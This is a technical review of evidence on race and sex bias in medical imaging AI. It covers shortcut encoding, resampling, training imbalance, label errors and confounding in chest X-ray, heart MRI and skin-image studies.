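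A network might compute two features whose sum indicates disease and whose difference indicates sex. If its final layer diagnoses disease from the sum alone, it treats women and men identically. But a new final layer trained to predict sex could subtract one feature from the other and recover everyone's sex perfectly. If such a test finds no race or sex information in the features, the original final layer can't be using any, but finding that information doesn't show that the layer uses it.

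The researchers then applied the test to four networks and measured how well their features revealed race in CheXpert X-rays:

| Source of the features | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Model trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
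| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on photographs cannot have learned to use race as a shortcut for detecting lung disease, yet its features predicted race as accurately as the disease models' features did. The test was similarly misleading for sex, with AUROCs above 0.90 for both the photograph model and the disease models. General-purpose image features evidently retain enough detail to separate the groups.

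The team also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its diagnoses were no better, with an AUROC of 0.86 for both "no finding" and pleural effusion, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary disease model. The joint training should have improved them if race or sex helped with diagnosis and the ordinary model was not already using it fully. The main directions of variation in the joint network's features also separated disease from sex and race, as in the invented example.

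This is evidence against strong reliance, but weaker reliance remains possible. In statistical tests, the ordinary disease model's output for pleural effusion was distributed differently for Black patients than for White and Asian patients. The difference could come from a shortcut or from real differences in how severe the effusions were. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat a model's encoding of patient characteristics and its use of them as separate quantities in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

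### Resampling the test set

A gap in error rates can also arise because the groups in the test set differ in other ways. Black patients in CheXpert were 5 to 8 years younger on average than Asian and White patients, and younger people more often have clear X-rays. A model that associates youth with health will therefore tend to mislabel sick Black patients as healthy more often, even if it doesn't use race.

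Test-set resampling checks for this. The researchers draw patients from the test set repeatedly, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, until the racial groups have equal numbers, similar ages and the same rate of disease. They don't retrain the model. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, this removed most of the racial gap in underdiagnosis:

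| Sick patients labelled healthy | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Boston, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Boston, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

Swapping the training data supported the same conclusion. When tested on CheXpert, the model trained in Boston and the model trained on CheXpert both underdiagnosed 23% of Black patients. When tested on Boston patients, both underdiagnosed 25%. The gap therefore varied with the test patients rather than the training data, although the models could also have learned the same bias from both training sets.

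For pleural effusion, however, the gap remained after resampling. The model detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients on the original CheXpert test set, and 72% and 78% after resampling, so differences in age and disease rate could not account for the gap. Black patients also had fewer false alarms, which suggests that they received lower scores in general. But their AUROC after resampling was also lower, at 0.85 against 0.87 for White patients, so the model was slightly worse at distinguishing Black patients with effusion from those without it.

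Resampling helps find the cause of a gap, but it does not make the gap harmless. If a hospital's Black patients are younger than its other patients and the model underdiagnoses young people, the model will still miss disease in a larger share of sick Black patients than of other sick patients.

### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models rely on patients' group membership by training 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with 12 settings and three random starting points for each combination. For each task and grouping, they compared how strongly the models encoded group membership with how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

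| Task | Patient groups | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Models that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger gaps. Yang and colleagues conclude that medical AI uses demographic shortcuts. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes the same kind of correlation as a general test for shortcuts. An earlier comparison by Glocker and colleagues fits the pattern. The chest X-ray foundation model they tested had larger gaps than the network trained on CheXpert, and its features also differed more by sex and race.

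However, a correlation across models between how strongly they encode race and the errors they make can have another cause. Some training settings make a network learn less overall, which could both weaken its encoding of race and change its errors. For age, part of the relationship may be medically justified, because older people have more disease.

Attempts to correct the models are a stronger test because they deliberately change the training. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed cases between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several methods closed the gap with little loss of AUROC. One of them, DANN, made the patient's group harder to predict from the features, as in the retrained pneumonia model. But GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high errors and is not designed to hide group membership,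 also worked. A smaller gap after correction therefore does not prove that the original model relied on a shortcut. For "no finding", the fairer models had larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well the predicted risks matched the actual rates.

Corrections made with one hospital's data often failed elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient group, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another 3 the two were only weakly related. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung with sex and race combined.

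For example, an ordinary model trained on CheXpert, a set of X-rays from Stanford, had nearly equal underdiagnosis rates for women and men on that dataset. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points that testing on Stanford data alone would not have revealed.

Across 42 external comparisons, models chosen for encoding group membership least had smaller gaps than models chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. This is useful to a developer who has no data from the hospital where the model will be used. But the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ is far smaller than 42 results could support, probably because the test compared resampled estimates, as in the CheXzero study. The evidence on race is narrower than the evidence on sex and age because only one of the five external collections, CheXpert, records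 race.

### Fat and artefacts in heart MRI

Researchers have located much of the racial signal in MRI scans. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied heart scans from 218 Black and 218 White people in UK Biobank, a large British research collection. They matched each Black person with a White person of the same sex and nearly the same age, and trained a network to predict race from different versions of the scans.

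| Input | Correct predictions of race |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Experts' outlines of the heart, without the image | 74.2% |
| Image cropped around the heart | 55.4% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the cropped image revealed very little. The network had evidently been using the area around the heart. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, support this. They peaked on anatomy outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, in 42% of test images, on image artefacts in another 50%, and on the heart in only 6%. The artefacts may also involve fat, because movement during an MRI scan can produce faint copies of the skin and fat layers across the image.

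Lee and colleagues next looked at models that outline the heart's chambers and muscle. Training these models on images cropped around the heart reduced the difference in Dice score between Black and White people, but the remaining difference was significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that real differences in heart anatomy may explain some of it, along with fat left in the images because all the crops had to be the same size. They positioned the crops using the experts' outlines. A hospital would not have these for a new patient, so another program would first have to find the heart.

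They also consider encoding a likely cause of the gap, but one of their own results weakens that argument. They trained outlining models on five mixes of patients, from all Black to all White, and each model's features predicted race with about 95% accuracy. Encoding was therefore about equally strong in every model, yet earlier work by the same group found that the performance gap depends on the training mix. A model may have to encode race for such a gap to appear, but the 
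encoding doesn't determine the size of the gap.

Scan date was a possible confounder, because the White participants had by chance been scanned earlier on average. Lee and colleagues repeated the outlining experiment with people matched by scan year and found the same pattern. Body composition is harder to separate from race, because the Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6 against 26.9) and the study did not match people on it.

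### Hiding the shortcut

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent a network from recognising race, so that it couldn't use race as a shortcut. They used image augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and distorted them as a fisheye lens would. The method needs no information about patients' race or sex.

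| | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (mean AUROC), original images | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Recognition (mean AUROC), distorted images | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Gap in diagnostic error rate, original images | 0.055 | 0.208 | 0.027 |
| Gap in diagnostic error rate, distorted images | 0.052 | 0.179 | 0.021 |

The abstract reports relative reductions in the gaps of 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. In absolute terms, the racial gap shrank by 0.3 percentage points and the sex gap by 0.6, and the confidence intervals before and after overlap almost completely. The network could still recognise sex almost perfectly, so hiding sex cannot explain why the sex gap had the largest relative reduction. When measured as the difference in AUROC, the sex gap grew from 0.010 to 0.014.

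The reductions were larger for brain MRI. Distortion cut the AUROC for recognising sex from 0.86 to 0.56, and the sex gap in errors when detecting Alzheimer's disease fell from 0.258 to 0.178. But the dataset had only 272 people, probably about 55 of them in the test set, so a few patients could account for much of the change.

### Auditing the data before training

In *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets* (August 2026), The Jerusalem Post describes a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed to look for possible shortcuts in data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Mathias Unberath, one of the developers, gave the newspaper an example from skin photographs. Doctors at a cancer clinic often place a ruler beside a growth to track its size, so a network may learn to associate rulers with cancer.

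Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe the tool, called G-AUDIT. A shortcut has to be informative about the diagnosis and visible in the image, and G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately. The first, utility, is the mutual information between an attribute *A*, such as sex or camera type, and the diagnosis *Y*:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

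*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. G-AUDIT rescales the result so that 0 means knowing the attribute doesn't help predict the diagnosis and 1 means it determines the diagnosis. The tool measures the second property, detectability, by training a network to predict the attribute from the image and calculating the mutual information between the predictions and the attribute's true values. If the disease changes the image, the tool does this separately for sick and healthy patients, because otherwise the network could predict the attribute just by recognising the disease.

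Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about malignancy, so a network could not have improved its predictions in this collection by using it as a shortcut. The year and the original image size were more of a risk as shortcuts, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. Both remained detectable after the researchers resized all the images.

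Even a utility of 0.05 would raise correct guesses on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers from 50% to about 63%. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark with a similar utility to the images and trained a model on them. When they reversed the relationship between mark and diagnosis in the test images, the model's AUROC fell by about 0.2. This tests reliance directly because only the mark changes. *Data AUDIT* (2023), the tool's forerunner, used inserted artefacts in the same way. Nobody can run the same test for race, because it would require altering every trace of race in a patient's X-ray without changing anything else.

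G-AUDIT can check only recorded attributes, and a specialist still has to judge whether a risky attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of disease. Low utility also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. A model could do worse on dark skin because it was trained on few examples of it, even if skin colour had no association with the diagnosis. The researchers have tested the tool on skin images, medical notes and intensive-care records, but not on X-rays or MRI.

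### What recognition may mean for reconstruction

None of these studies tested a reconstruction model, so any conclusion about reconstruction is an inference. Incomplete scanner data probably still contain information about race and sex, since X-rays did even after Gichoya and colleagues removed most of the fine detail. A reconstruction model could therefore produce different results for different groups even if no one enters the patient's race or sex.

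Relying on race would carry a different risk in reconstruction than in diagnosis. A diagnostic model can learn a misleading association between race and a disease label. A reconstruction model learns to reproduce each patient's own complete image, so traces of race would help it only where they helped to predict anatomy. Filling in a missing fat layer with a pattern typical of similar people might make the image more accurate, but it would do harm when the patient differed from those people.

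Testing whether a reconstruction network encodes race would reveal little, because a network that reproduces a patient's anatomy has to preserve whatever in that anatomy reveals race. It would be more useful to measure errors against the reference image and compare them between racial groups, ideally among people with similar body composition, and to score the organ of interest separately from its surroundings. In the heart scans that Lee and colleagues studied, most of the racial signal lay outside the heart. A score for the whole image could therefore show a racial gap that came entirely from the surrounding fat, even if the heart was reconstructed equally well across groups, or it could hide a gap in the heart itself.

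## What else can produce a gap, and can the causes be separated?

A diagnostic model can do worse for one group without using race or sex as a shortcut. Its developers may have trained it on too few people from that group, or the group's scans may be harder to read. The reference diagnoses may contain more mistakes for that group, or the groups' test patients may differ in age, illness or hospital. These causes need different remedies but can produce very similar error rates.

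### Too few training examples

Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, trained a network to outline the heart on MRI scans of 4,410 healthy people in UK Biobank, then tested it on another 1,250. The training set had nearly equal numbers of women and men, and both sexes had a mean Dice score of about 0.913. It was 81% White, and the scores differed by race:

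| Group | People in training set | People in test set | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,570 | 1,025 | 0.924 |
| Asian | 313 | 83 | 0.883 |
| Black | 190 | 47 | 0.860 |
| Other | 144 | 34 | 0.860 |
| Mixed | 136 | 34 | 0.845 |
| Chinese | 87 | 27 | 0.838 |

The errors also affected a measurement doctors use, the ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat). The average error was 2.1 percentage points for White people, 3.3 for Black people and 4.7 for Chinese people.

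The groups' scores fall in the same order as their numbers in the training data, as they would if imbalance were the cause. The mixed group's result fits this explanation less well. Many people in that group presumably have some White ancestry, so their hearts should resemble the training images at least as closely as those of Black and Asian people do, yet they scored lower than both groups.

A direct test has to vary the training mix and hold everything else constant. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues did this in *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022), using scans from the same collection. They trained each network on scans from 176 people, changed only the share of one group, and tested every version on 84 people, split evenly between the two groups. The table gives median Dice scores from two separate experiments.

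| Minority share of training set | Black | White | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

This is strong evidence that the training mix can cause a racial gap. Adding the first 44 Black people to the training set raised the score for Black people by 0.032, and adding the next 44 raised it by only 0.008. The score for White people did not fall until they were a small minority of the training set or absent from it. In a third experiment, which varied the share of women, scores did not differ significantly between the sexes at any mix.

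The controlled experiment also suggests that something besides training imbalance probably contributed to the gap in the larger study. A network trained without any images of Black people's hearts scored 0.029 lower for Black people than for White people. The network in the larger study was trained on images of 190 Black people's hearts, yet its gap was 0.064, more than double. One study reports medians and the other means, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

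*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports a strong link between the share of women in a chest X-ray training set and the gap in results between the sexes. But for some diseases, the network did worse on women even when it was trained only on women's images. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) reports that changing the sex mix of the training data made little difference to a neural network for skin cancer, which was more accurate for men throughout. Du and colleagues also found that balancing the training data barely changed the sex gap in brain MRI reconstruction.

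Balancing the training data works in some studies and not in others. The heart experiments suggest that it helps most when a group is nearly absent from the data and its images differ in a way that matters for the task. Women already make up more than 40% of the large X-ray collections, so adding a few more images of women does little. Balancing also can't correct a gap caused by something other than imbalance in the data.

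Which part of the model learns from balanced data also matters. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained some networks on equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories and used those networks to extract image features. Models built on these features still had false-alarm rates that differed by race, as did models built on a network with random weights. But in every case they trained the final step, which turned the features into a diagnosis, on unbalanced data.

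### Adding synthetic images

If a collection has too few images from one group, developers can generate more. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to produce skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI slices for rare combinations of disease and patient group. Doctors chose one image from each pair of generated images, and the researchers used these choices to steer the model towards realistic signs of disease. They then trained diagnostic models on both real and synthetic images.

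The paper reports a fairness improvement of 80% for chest X-rays. That figure is the average of four percentage changes, which differ widely:

| Measure (women and men, chest X-rays) | Ordinary model | With standard synthetic images | With FairGen | Improvement with FairGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup performance score (higher is better) | 25.62 | 39.21 | 61.08 | 138% |
| Gap in share of patients given a diagnosis | 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 87% |
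| Gap in share of disease found | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 20% |
| Range of accuracy between groups | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 75% |

FairGen reduced the gap in the share of disease found, the measure closest to underdiagnosis, by only a fifth. Images from Stable Diffusion, a standard generator, reduced it more. For skin photographs and brain scans, FairGen reduced the gap by more than 60%, while Stable Diffusion's images widened it slightly.

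For X-rays, the AUROC was 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men with the standard synthetic images, and FairGen raised the men's figure to 0.74. Synthetic images can therefore narrow a gap without making the better-served group worse off, but the result depends on how developers generate them. FairGen also gives some patients more weight when training the diagnostic model, so the images may not account for all of the improvement.

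The X-ray task had a weakness too, because Li and colleagues took the COVID-19 images from a different collection than most of the others. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a standard network can identify which collection an X-ray came from almost perfectly. A model could therefore use the source of an image to classify it as COVID-19. This would work for both women and men, so the results would look more equal than they would be in a hospital.

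A generator also learns from the same limited scans as the diagnostic model. It can give a rare group more weight in training, but it has no independent information about how disease looks in people missing from those scans.

### Anatomy and task difficulty

Some scans are harder to read for both people and AI models. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast tissue, which can cast a shadow over the lower lungs on a chest X-ray and make them harder for radiologists to examine. Researchers had suggested that this explains why some models perform worse for women.

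Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on the NIH and CheXpert X-rays in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (which uses "gender" to mean recorded sex). They trained networks on sets of X-rays in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, and repeated each experiment on ten different splits of the data. They used only one X-ray per patient because some patients had more than a hundred and could have dominated the results.

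If imbalance alone caused the gap, the networks should do better on whichever sex was the majority in the training data. For most diseases, they did better on the same sex at every mix. They detected pneumothorax (air around the lung) better in men at every training mix in the NIH data, but better in women in CheXpert. An anatomical difference should favor the same sex at both hospitals unless something else outweighs it.

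The researchers then cut off the bottom two fifths of every X-ray, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. This is good evidence that breast shadows are not the main cause of the gap. The evidence is weaker for diseases at the base of the lungs, because the crop removes the area where the shadows would hide them.

A final experiment suggested that the gap came from the test data. Networks trained on either hospital's data showed a large sex gap for pneumothorax only when tested on NIH patients. Weng and colleagues conclude that unknown features of the datasets cause the gap.

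Chest drains may be one cause of a gap. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models more often miss the condition in patients without a drain. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without, in both sexes. If 70% of the men's X-rays and 40% of the women's show a drain, the model will find 81% of the men's cases and 72% of the women's. This nine-point gap would appear even though the model detects pneumothorax equally well in men and women with the same drain status.

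Researchers can measure difficulty separately from representation by training a model on each group alone. Lee and colleagues did this in 2022, and networks trained and tested on one race scored 0.953 or 0.944 for White people, 0.970 for Black people and 0.974 for Asian people. White people's hearts were therefore harder to outline, and the researchers suggest that these hearts vary more in shape. The added difficulty may be why a half-and-half training set favoured the minority groups. Researchers can also check whether the difficulty comes from the images by comparing the model with human readers or with a conventional reconstruction of the same scan.

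### Unequal reference diagnoses

All these measurements assume the reference diagnosis is correct. If it misses more disease in one group than in another, that group's error rates will be wrong, which can hide a model's poor performance.

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 200 who are sick. The reference diagnoses are all correct in group A, but 50 of the sick people in group B are wrongly recorded as healthy. One model detects 80% of the sick people in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people. A second model, trained on the faulty diagnoses, misses the same 50 people.

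| | Disease really found | Measured share found | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either model | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Group B, fair model | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 120 of 850 (14%) |
| Group B, model that copies the mistakes | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 850 (9%) |

The fair model appears to raise too many false alarms in group B because it correctly identifies 40 sick people who are labeled healthy in the reference, while the unfair model appears to perform almost equally across groups.

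Diagnoses can be unequal in this way. In the United States, doctors more often miss or delay the diagnosis of one form of cardiac amyloidosis, a buildup of protein in the heart, when the patient is Black. Yet in the health system studied in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, the condition was about five times as common in Black patients as in other groups.

In the large X-ray collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Such software can record "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the previous X-ray showed disease. Weng and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when they favoured X-rays labelled with a disease than when they chose randomly from each patient's X-rays, which suggests that many "no finding" labels are wrong. *CheXclusion* (2020), which shares several authors with the 2021 underdiagnosis paper, called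 these labels "silver" at best and warned that errors in them could compound a model's own errors.

The remedy is to have experts relabel a random sample from each group without knowing who belongs to which, or to check the labels against biopsies or later outcomes. In the heart experiments by Lee and colleagues, ten experts each outlined the hearts of a random mix of participants without knowing their race or sex. The labels in the larger heart study were less protected from bias. Its experts also didn't know participants' race or sex, but two hospital cardiologists outlined 685 of the scans and other laboratories outlined the rest. If the cardiologists had drawn hearts slightly differently and handled more of the minority participants' scans, the network would have scored lower for those participants. Puyol-Antón and colleagues adjusted for where the scans were outlined, and the racial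 gap remained.

In reconstruction, the reference image serves as the label, and it can also be worse for one group. Suppose the network's true squared error is 0.0005 for everyone, but noise in the reference image adds 0.0005 for smaller patients and 0.001 for larger ones. If the two errors are unrelated, the measured errors are 0.001 and 0.0015, so reconstructions for larger patients score 1.8 dB lower even though they are just as accurate.

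### The dispute over underdiagnosis

The best-known study in this field found in 2021 that X-ray models more often label sick women and Black patients healthy. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not separate a biased model from biased data.

Part of their case concerns the mix of patients. The groups differed in age, and so in how often their X-rays were clear. These are the shares of women's X-rays in CheXpert with the label "no finding":

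| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

A model that associates youth with health would miss more disease in the younger groups and raise fewer false alarms there. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed this combination.

The critics also argued that the test could not show whether a model had learned underdiagnosis from its training labels. The researchers had split each collection at random, so the training and test labels came from the same source. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group, the mistakes would appear in both sets, and a model that copied them would look fair. If the test labels were accurate, the training labels would be too, and the model could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

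Label errors could make the test miss an unfair model, but they explain the published gap less well than the patient mix does. In the example with groups A and B, missed diagnoses in the reference gave the fair model more false alarms in the affected group, but the 2021 study found fewer false alarms in that group. Later resampling of CheXpert and the Boston X-rays removed most of the racial gap for "no finding", which supports the patient mix as the explanation.

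Lotfinia and colleagues write that Mukherjee and colleagues also argued, in a separate letter, that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference to group membership.

The original study, by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, defined bias as any difference in performance between groups, whatever its cause. An obvious defence of the study is that a missed disease harms the patient regardless of why it was missed. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences could be equally harmful, and do not suggest that the models are fair. A hospital needs the raw error rates to decide whether to use a model, while a developer who wants to correct it needs to know the cause.

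Lotfinia and colleagues have since tested how much of the racial gap comes from combining different patients. They built 117 models, one for each pairing of nine feature-extracting networks with 13 X-ray findings, and compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest false-alarm rates.

| Patients compared | Median gap in false alarms, per 100 X-rays without the finding | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
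|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 21 | 3 | 117 of 117 |
| Boston only | 12 | 4 | 107 of 117 |
| Stanford only | 6 | 3 | 54 of 117 |

Differences between hospitals accounted for much of the overall gap. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and most of the Asian ones came from Stanford. The Stanford comparison therefore has no Hispanic group, and having one fewer group tends by itself to reduce the difference between the highest and lowest groups.

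When the researchers compared patients from the same hospital, of similar age and with the same X-ray view (taken from the front or the back), 88 models still had a significant racial gap in false alarms, so those three factors do not fully explain the gap. No model had a significant racial gap in AUROC within a hospital, which suggests that the groups differ mainly in how high the models score them. If so, changing the threshold would help more than retraining. But in the most finely divided comparison, the average AUROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.14 to be significant, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap.

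### What test data cannot tell apart

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses causal diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to effects, to show why further analysis of the same data may not settle such disputes. In the simplest case, the disease changes the image and leads to the diagnosis, while the patient's group affects only features unrelated to the disease. Knowing the group then provides no information about the disease beyond what its signs already provide.

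An arrow from the group to any other part of the diagram breaks this rule. Jones and colleagues describe three such arrows and give a legitimate and an unfair example of each:

| The group affects | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to the skin clinics that supply the data |
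| How the disease looks | Breast density changes how cancer appears in women and men | Referral rules send patients in different places for scans at different stages of disease |
| How people label it | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software reads reports in one language less accurately than in another |

The legitimate and unfair examples in the same row can produce identical data. The model should use the information in the legitimate cases. For example, hiding a patient's age would make it worse at recognising Alzheimer's disease. In the unfair cases, using the information would repeat an existing injustice in new diagnoses. To tell the two apart, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased hospital.

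Causes from different rows can look alike too. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have the same faint shadow on an X-ray, and the reference diagnosis is "sick" for 80 people in group A but only 50 in group B. The shadow may be harmless more often in group B, and then the model should learn the difference. Or 80 people in each group may be sick and doctors missed 30 in group B, and then someone should correct the labels. The images and labels are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as biopsies, can tell them apart.

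The way patients enter a dataset can also create a correlation that doesn't exist outside it. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes a hospital that offers lung screening in an area full of students. Few locals are old enough or at high enough risk to qualify, so most of the high-risk participants travel from elsewhere. A model trained on this hospital's data could learn to treat living far away as a sign of high risk.

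Published explanations cannot replace this kind of evidence. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, classed 38% of reported sources of bias as data representation problems and 19% as labelling problems. The review warns that these percentages reflect how often papers report each source, not how much of the gap it causes.

### Matching, stratifying and adjusting

Researchers have three common ways to compare similar people across groups. In matching, they pair each person in one group with a similar person in the other, as Alqarni and colleagues did with age and prostate size. In stratifying, they divide everyone into bands, such as age ranges, and compare the groups within each band. In adjusting, they fit a statistical model to estimate the gap between people whose other characteristics are the same.

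A gap can disappear when patients are stratified by another characteristic, such as age. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant within-hospital differences in AUROC between patients with different types of health insurance in 59 of their 117 models. But 81% of the X-rays from patients with Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, came from people aged 60 or over, compared with about 30% in the other insurance groups. Within age bands, no model had a significant difference, though the smaller groups also made differences harder to detect.

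A gap can also remain after adjustment for other possible causes. Puyol-Antón and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, body size, blood pressure, heart volumes and several other factors. The mean Dice score for Black people fell from 0.86 to 0.85 after adjustment, while the score for White people stayed at 0.93. The measured factors therefore do not explain the gap, but unmeasured ones still could, and the researchers suggest alcohol consumption and stress as possibilities. Because the test set included only 47 Black people, the adjustment also relies heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

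Whether to adjust depends on why the groups differ. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) estimates that Black patients had their first heart failure visit 3.0 years later in the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years later. The calculation assumes that everyone's disease progresses at the same average rate.

An invented example shows the effect of adjusting for severity in such a case. Suppose a model finds 60% of early cases and 90% of advanced cases in both groups. Each group has 100 sick people, of whom 80 in group A and 40 in group B are scanned while the disease is early.

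| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Early disease found | 48 of 80 | 24 of 40 |
| Advanced disease found | 18 of 20 | 54 of 60 |
| All disease found | 66% | 78% |

The raw results are better for group B because its disease is more often advanced, and advanced disease is easier to see. After adjustment for severity, the results are equal, which correctly describes the model. Neither result shows that only half as many people in group B as in group A learn of their disease early. If late referral is the injustice, severity is part of the harm, and adjusting for it hides that harm.

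If one group more often goes to hospitals with older scanners, unadjusted scores show whether that group gets worse images overall, while adjusting for scanner type shows whether the reconstruction software works equally well on similar scans.

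## How are sex and race recorded, reported and regulated?

Sex and race labels come from patients, hospital staff, researchers or software, and each source introduces different kinds of errors. Adjusting for age or scanner type does not correct errors that put patients in the wrong group. The public evidence for commercial products often has no race labels. The FDA's review of reconstruction software relies mostly on laboratory tests and overall image quality rather than on separate results by sex or race.

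### Where the labels come from

Patients may state their own sex and race on a form, or a clerk may guess them from the patient's appearance or name. Both kinds of entry go in the same field of the hospital record, so researchers who copy that field may not know whether the patient or the clerk supplied the answer. Many published papers do not report sex or race at all. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* reviewed 268 studies of AI for eye care from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 122 reported the patients' sex, 35 reported their gender, and 96 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. Among studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health, only 12 of 44 explained how the researchers had determined sex, and only 7 of 41 explained how they had determined race.

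Self-report is the usual standard for race, because race depends partly on how people see themselves and how others treat them, which no physical measurement can determine. But patients can only choose from the options on the form, and may choose differently on another form.

A few random errors in recorded sex or race can hide part of a gap between groups if one group is small. Suppose a model misses disease in 10% of the sick people in group A and 20% of those in group B, and there are 900 sick people in A and 100 in B. If 5% of each group are recorded as belonging to the other, the measured miss rate for B falls to about 17% while A's stays at about 10%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 7.

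| | Recorded as group A | Recorded as group B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in group A | 855 | 45 |
| Really in group B | 5 | 95 |
| Measured share of disease missed | 10.1% | 16.8% |

The measured gap is 6.7 percentage points instead of the true 10, because almost a third of the people recorded as group B belong to group A. A larger test set with the same rate of recording mistakes would narrow the uncertainty around 6.7 without correcting the error.

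Mistakes in recording race can also be systematic. Staff who judge race by appearance are more likely to record light-skinned Black patients as White than darker-skinned ones. The patients still recorded as Black would then have darker skin, on average, than Black patients as a whole. In photoacoustic imaging, where melanin degrades the image, this could make a racial gap in image quality look larger than it is.

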